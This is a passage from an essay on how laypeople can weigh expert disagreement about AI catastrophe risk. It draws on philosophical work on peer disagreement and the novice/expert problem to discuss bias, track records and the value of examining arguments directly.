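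Critics object that this would leave people with no firm opinions on anything controversial. Elga lists several ways to soften the problem, such as that people who disagree rarely share all their evidence, or that they may not be equals. Both could be true of disagreements about AI. Staff at the leading companies see systems that academics don't, and a forecaster may know less about machine learning than an engineer but more about how predictions go wrong.

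The sceptics and concerned forecasters in the 2023 study changed their views little in eight weeks of discussion, which is harder to explain. If each side had considered the other equally reliable, both should have moved much further. Perhaps each side had good independent reasons to trust its own judgment more, but they can't each have been more reliable than the other.

Even on Elga's view, it is unclear how far they should have moved. *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?* (2009) argues that several obvious ways of stating the view in terms of probability don't work. Suppose one person gives extinction a 1% chance and an equally reliable colleague gives it 30%. Two methods of averaging give them equal weight in some sense, but averaging the percentages gives 15.5%, while averaging the odds on a logarithmic scale gives about 6%.

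The equal weight view also has a problem when philosophers disagree about the view itself. *How to disagree about how to disagree* (Elga, 2010) concedes that always giving ground can produce incoherent advice in such cases, and suggests an exception for disagreement about disagreement. David Christensen, who also thinks people should give ground to their equals, told 3:16 AM that he suspects he is a bit more confident in this view than it allows. People who find it hard to apply such a rule to a dispute in philosophy will probably find it harder when their career depends on the answer.

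### Causes of error and signs of knowledge

A trait that predicts concern about AI may be a cause of error, a sign of knowledge, or neither. Working at an AI company could lead to both error and knowledge, because employees see unreleased systems and also have shares that may bias them. A nervous temperament could lead someone to overestimate danger, or to notice a real danger that calmer people miss. The correlation between the trait and concern is the same in each case, so it can't show which explanation is right.

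An explanation that makes concern look like an error can often make the lack of concern look like an error too. Social influence, for example, can keep someone worried among worried friends or sceptical among sceptical colleagues. Anyone who uses such an explanation against one side should check whether it is just as plausible for the other.

Familiarity with AI safety is the hardest trait to interpret. Researchers who know more about the subject tend to be slightly more concerned, and there are at least three possible reasons:

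- People who are already worried choose to read about it.
- The texts are persuasive and would worry readers whether or not the risk was high.
- The texts contain good evidence that the risk is high.

Only the last of these three explanations would give an outsider a reason to worry. A randomised trial of a course on AI safety could rule out the first by showing that the course changes people's minds. It couldn't separate the other two, because it wouldn't show whether the course brings people closer to the truth.

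Experts' belief in the claims of their field is better evidence for those claims when they can be tested independently. Astrologers know the most about astrology, and most of them presumably believe in it, but this is poor evidence that the stars affect our lives. Doctors' belief in antibiotics is much better evidence that the drugs work, because patients who would otherwise have died recover. AI safety falls somewhere in between, because researchers can test its claims about how present models behave, but not yet its claims about systems far more capable than people.

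Risk tolerance mainly affects what people want to do about a risk, not how large they think it is. Calling someone reckless or timid therefore doesn't show that their estimate is wrong.

Knowing someone's risk tolerance can still help us interpret what they say. Suppose a cautious researcher would stop AI development if the chance of catastrophe were above 1%, and a bold one only if it were above 20%. If both say AI is too dangerous to build, the bold researcher must think the chance is above 20%, while the cautious one might think it is only 2%.

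### Choosing between experts

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to choose between experts who disagree, but none of them settles the dispute about AI. The five are the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, what others think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Both sides include people with excellent credentials. Counting experts is misleading if many of them rely on the same few people. Nearly everyone also has some kind of stake in the matter. Goldman thinks bias can be especially hard for outsiders to detect when it affects a whole field, as when researchers exaggerate their findings to attract funding.

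Goldman says past records may be the best of the five, because claims that only an expert can judge today may later become easy for anyone to check. Few people can work out whether an eclipse will occur over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see it. Forecasts of AI's abilities have often become checkable in this way, unlike forecasts of whether it will turn against people.

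If a reader discounts everyone whose job, temperament or friends might have influenced them, she has nobody left to trust, and her estimate of the risk stays where it was before she listened to anyone. To get further, she has to look at the arguments themselves.

The best objection is that a lay reader will judge those arguments with her own biases and much less knowledge than the experts have. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it extremely unpromising for laypeople to try to settle the issue themselves, because experts' training gives them a significant advantage. A reader who likes new technology may also find the case for concern weak for much the same reasons that an AI company's founder does.

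The objection is partly right, but a biased reader will also be biased about whose motives to suspect, and she can't observe those motives directly. An argument at least has separate steps that people with opposite biases can check.

Accepting a point that is inconvenient for one's own side is another kind of testimony against interest. In the 2023 study, sceptics were about as confident as concerned participants that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. A reader with no expertise can reasonably rely on that agreement and focus on what is still disputed, such as whether people would stay in control.

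Goldman also thinks a layperson can learn something from a debate without being able to judge the evidence. If one expert answers every objection while the other repeatedly leaves objections unanswered, the first probably knows more. Speed and polish are much less reliable signs, because people can learn to debate well without knowing much about the subject.

Readers can reduce their own biases too. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, considers it part of being rational to allow for the ways we don't always respond best to evidence. For example, readers can list the weaknesses in their own case, which helped the students in the lawsuit experiment.

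A reader can still trust her judgment when bias is merely possible. Vavova rejects the rule that people must prove their own reliability before they trust themselves, because nobody could do so without already relying on their own judgment. A reader should be less confident in her conclusion only when she has a specific reason to think she has gone wrong, such as a salary from an AI company or a circle of friends who all agree. This applies whether she concludes that AI will probably be safe or that it probably won't.
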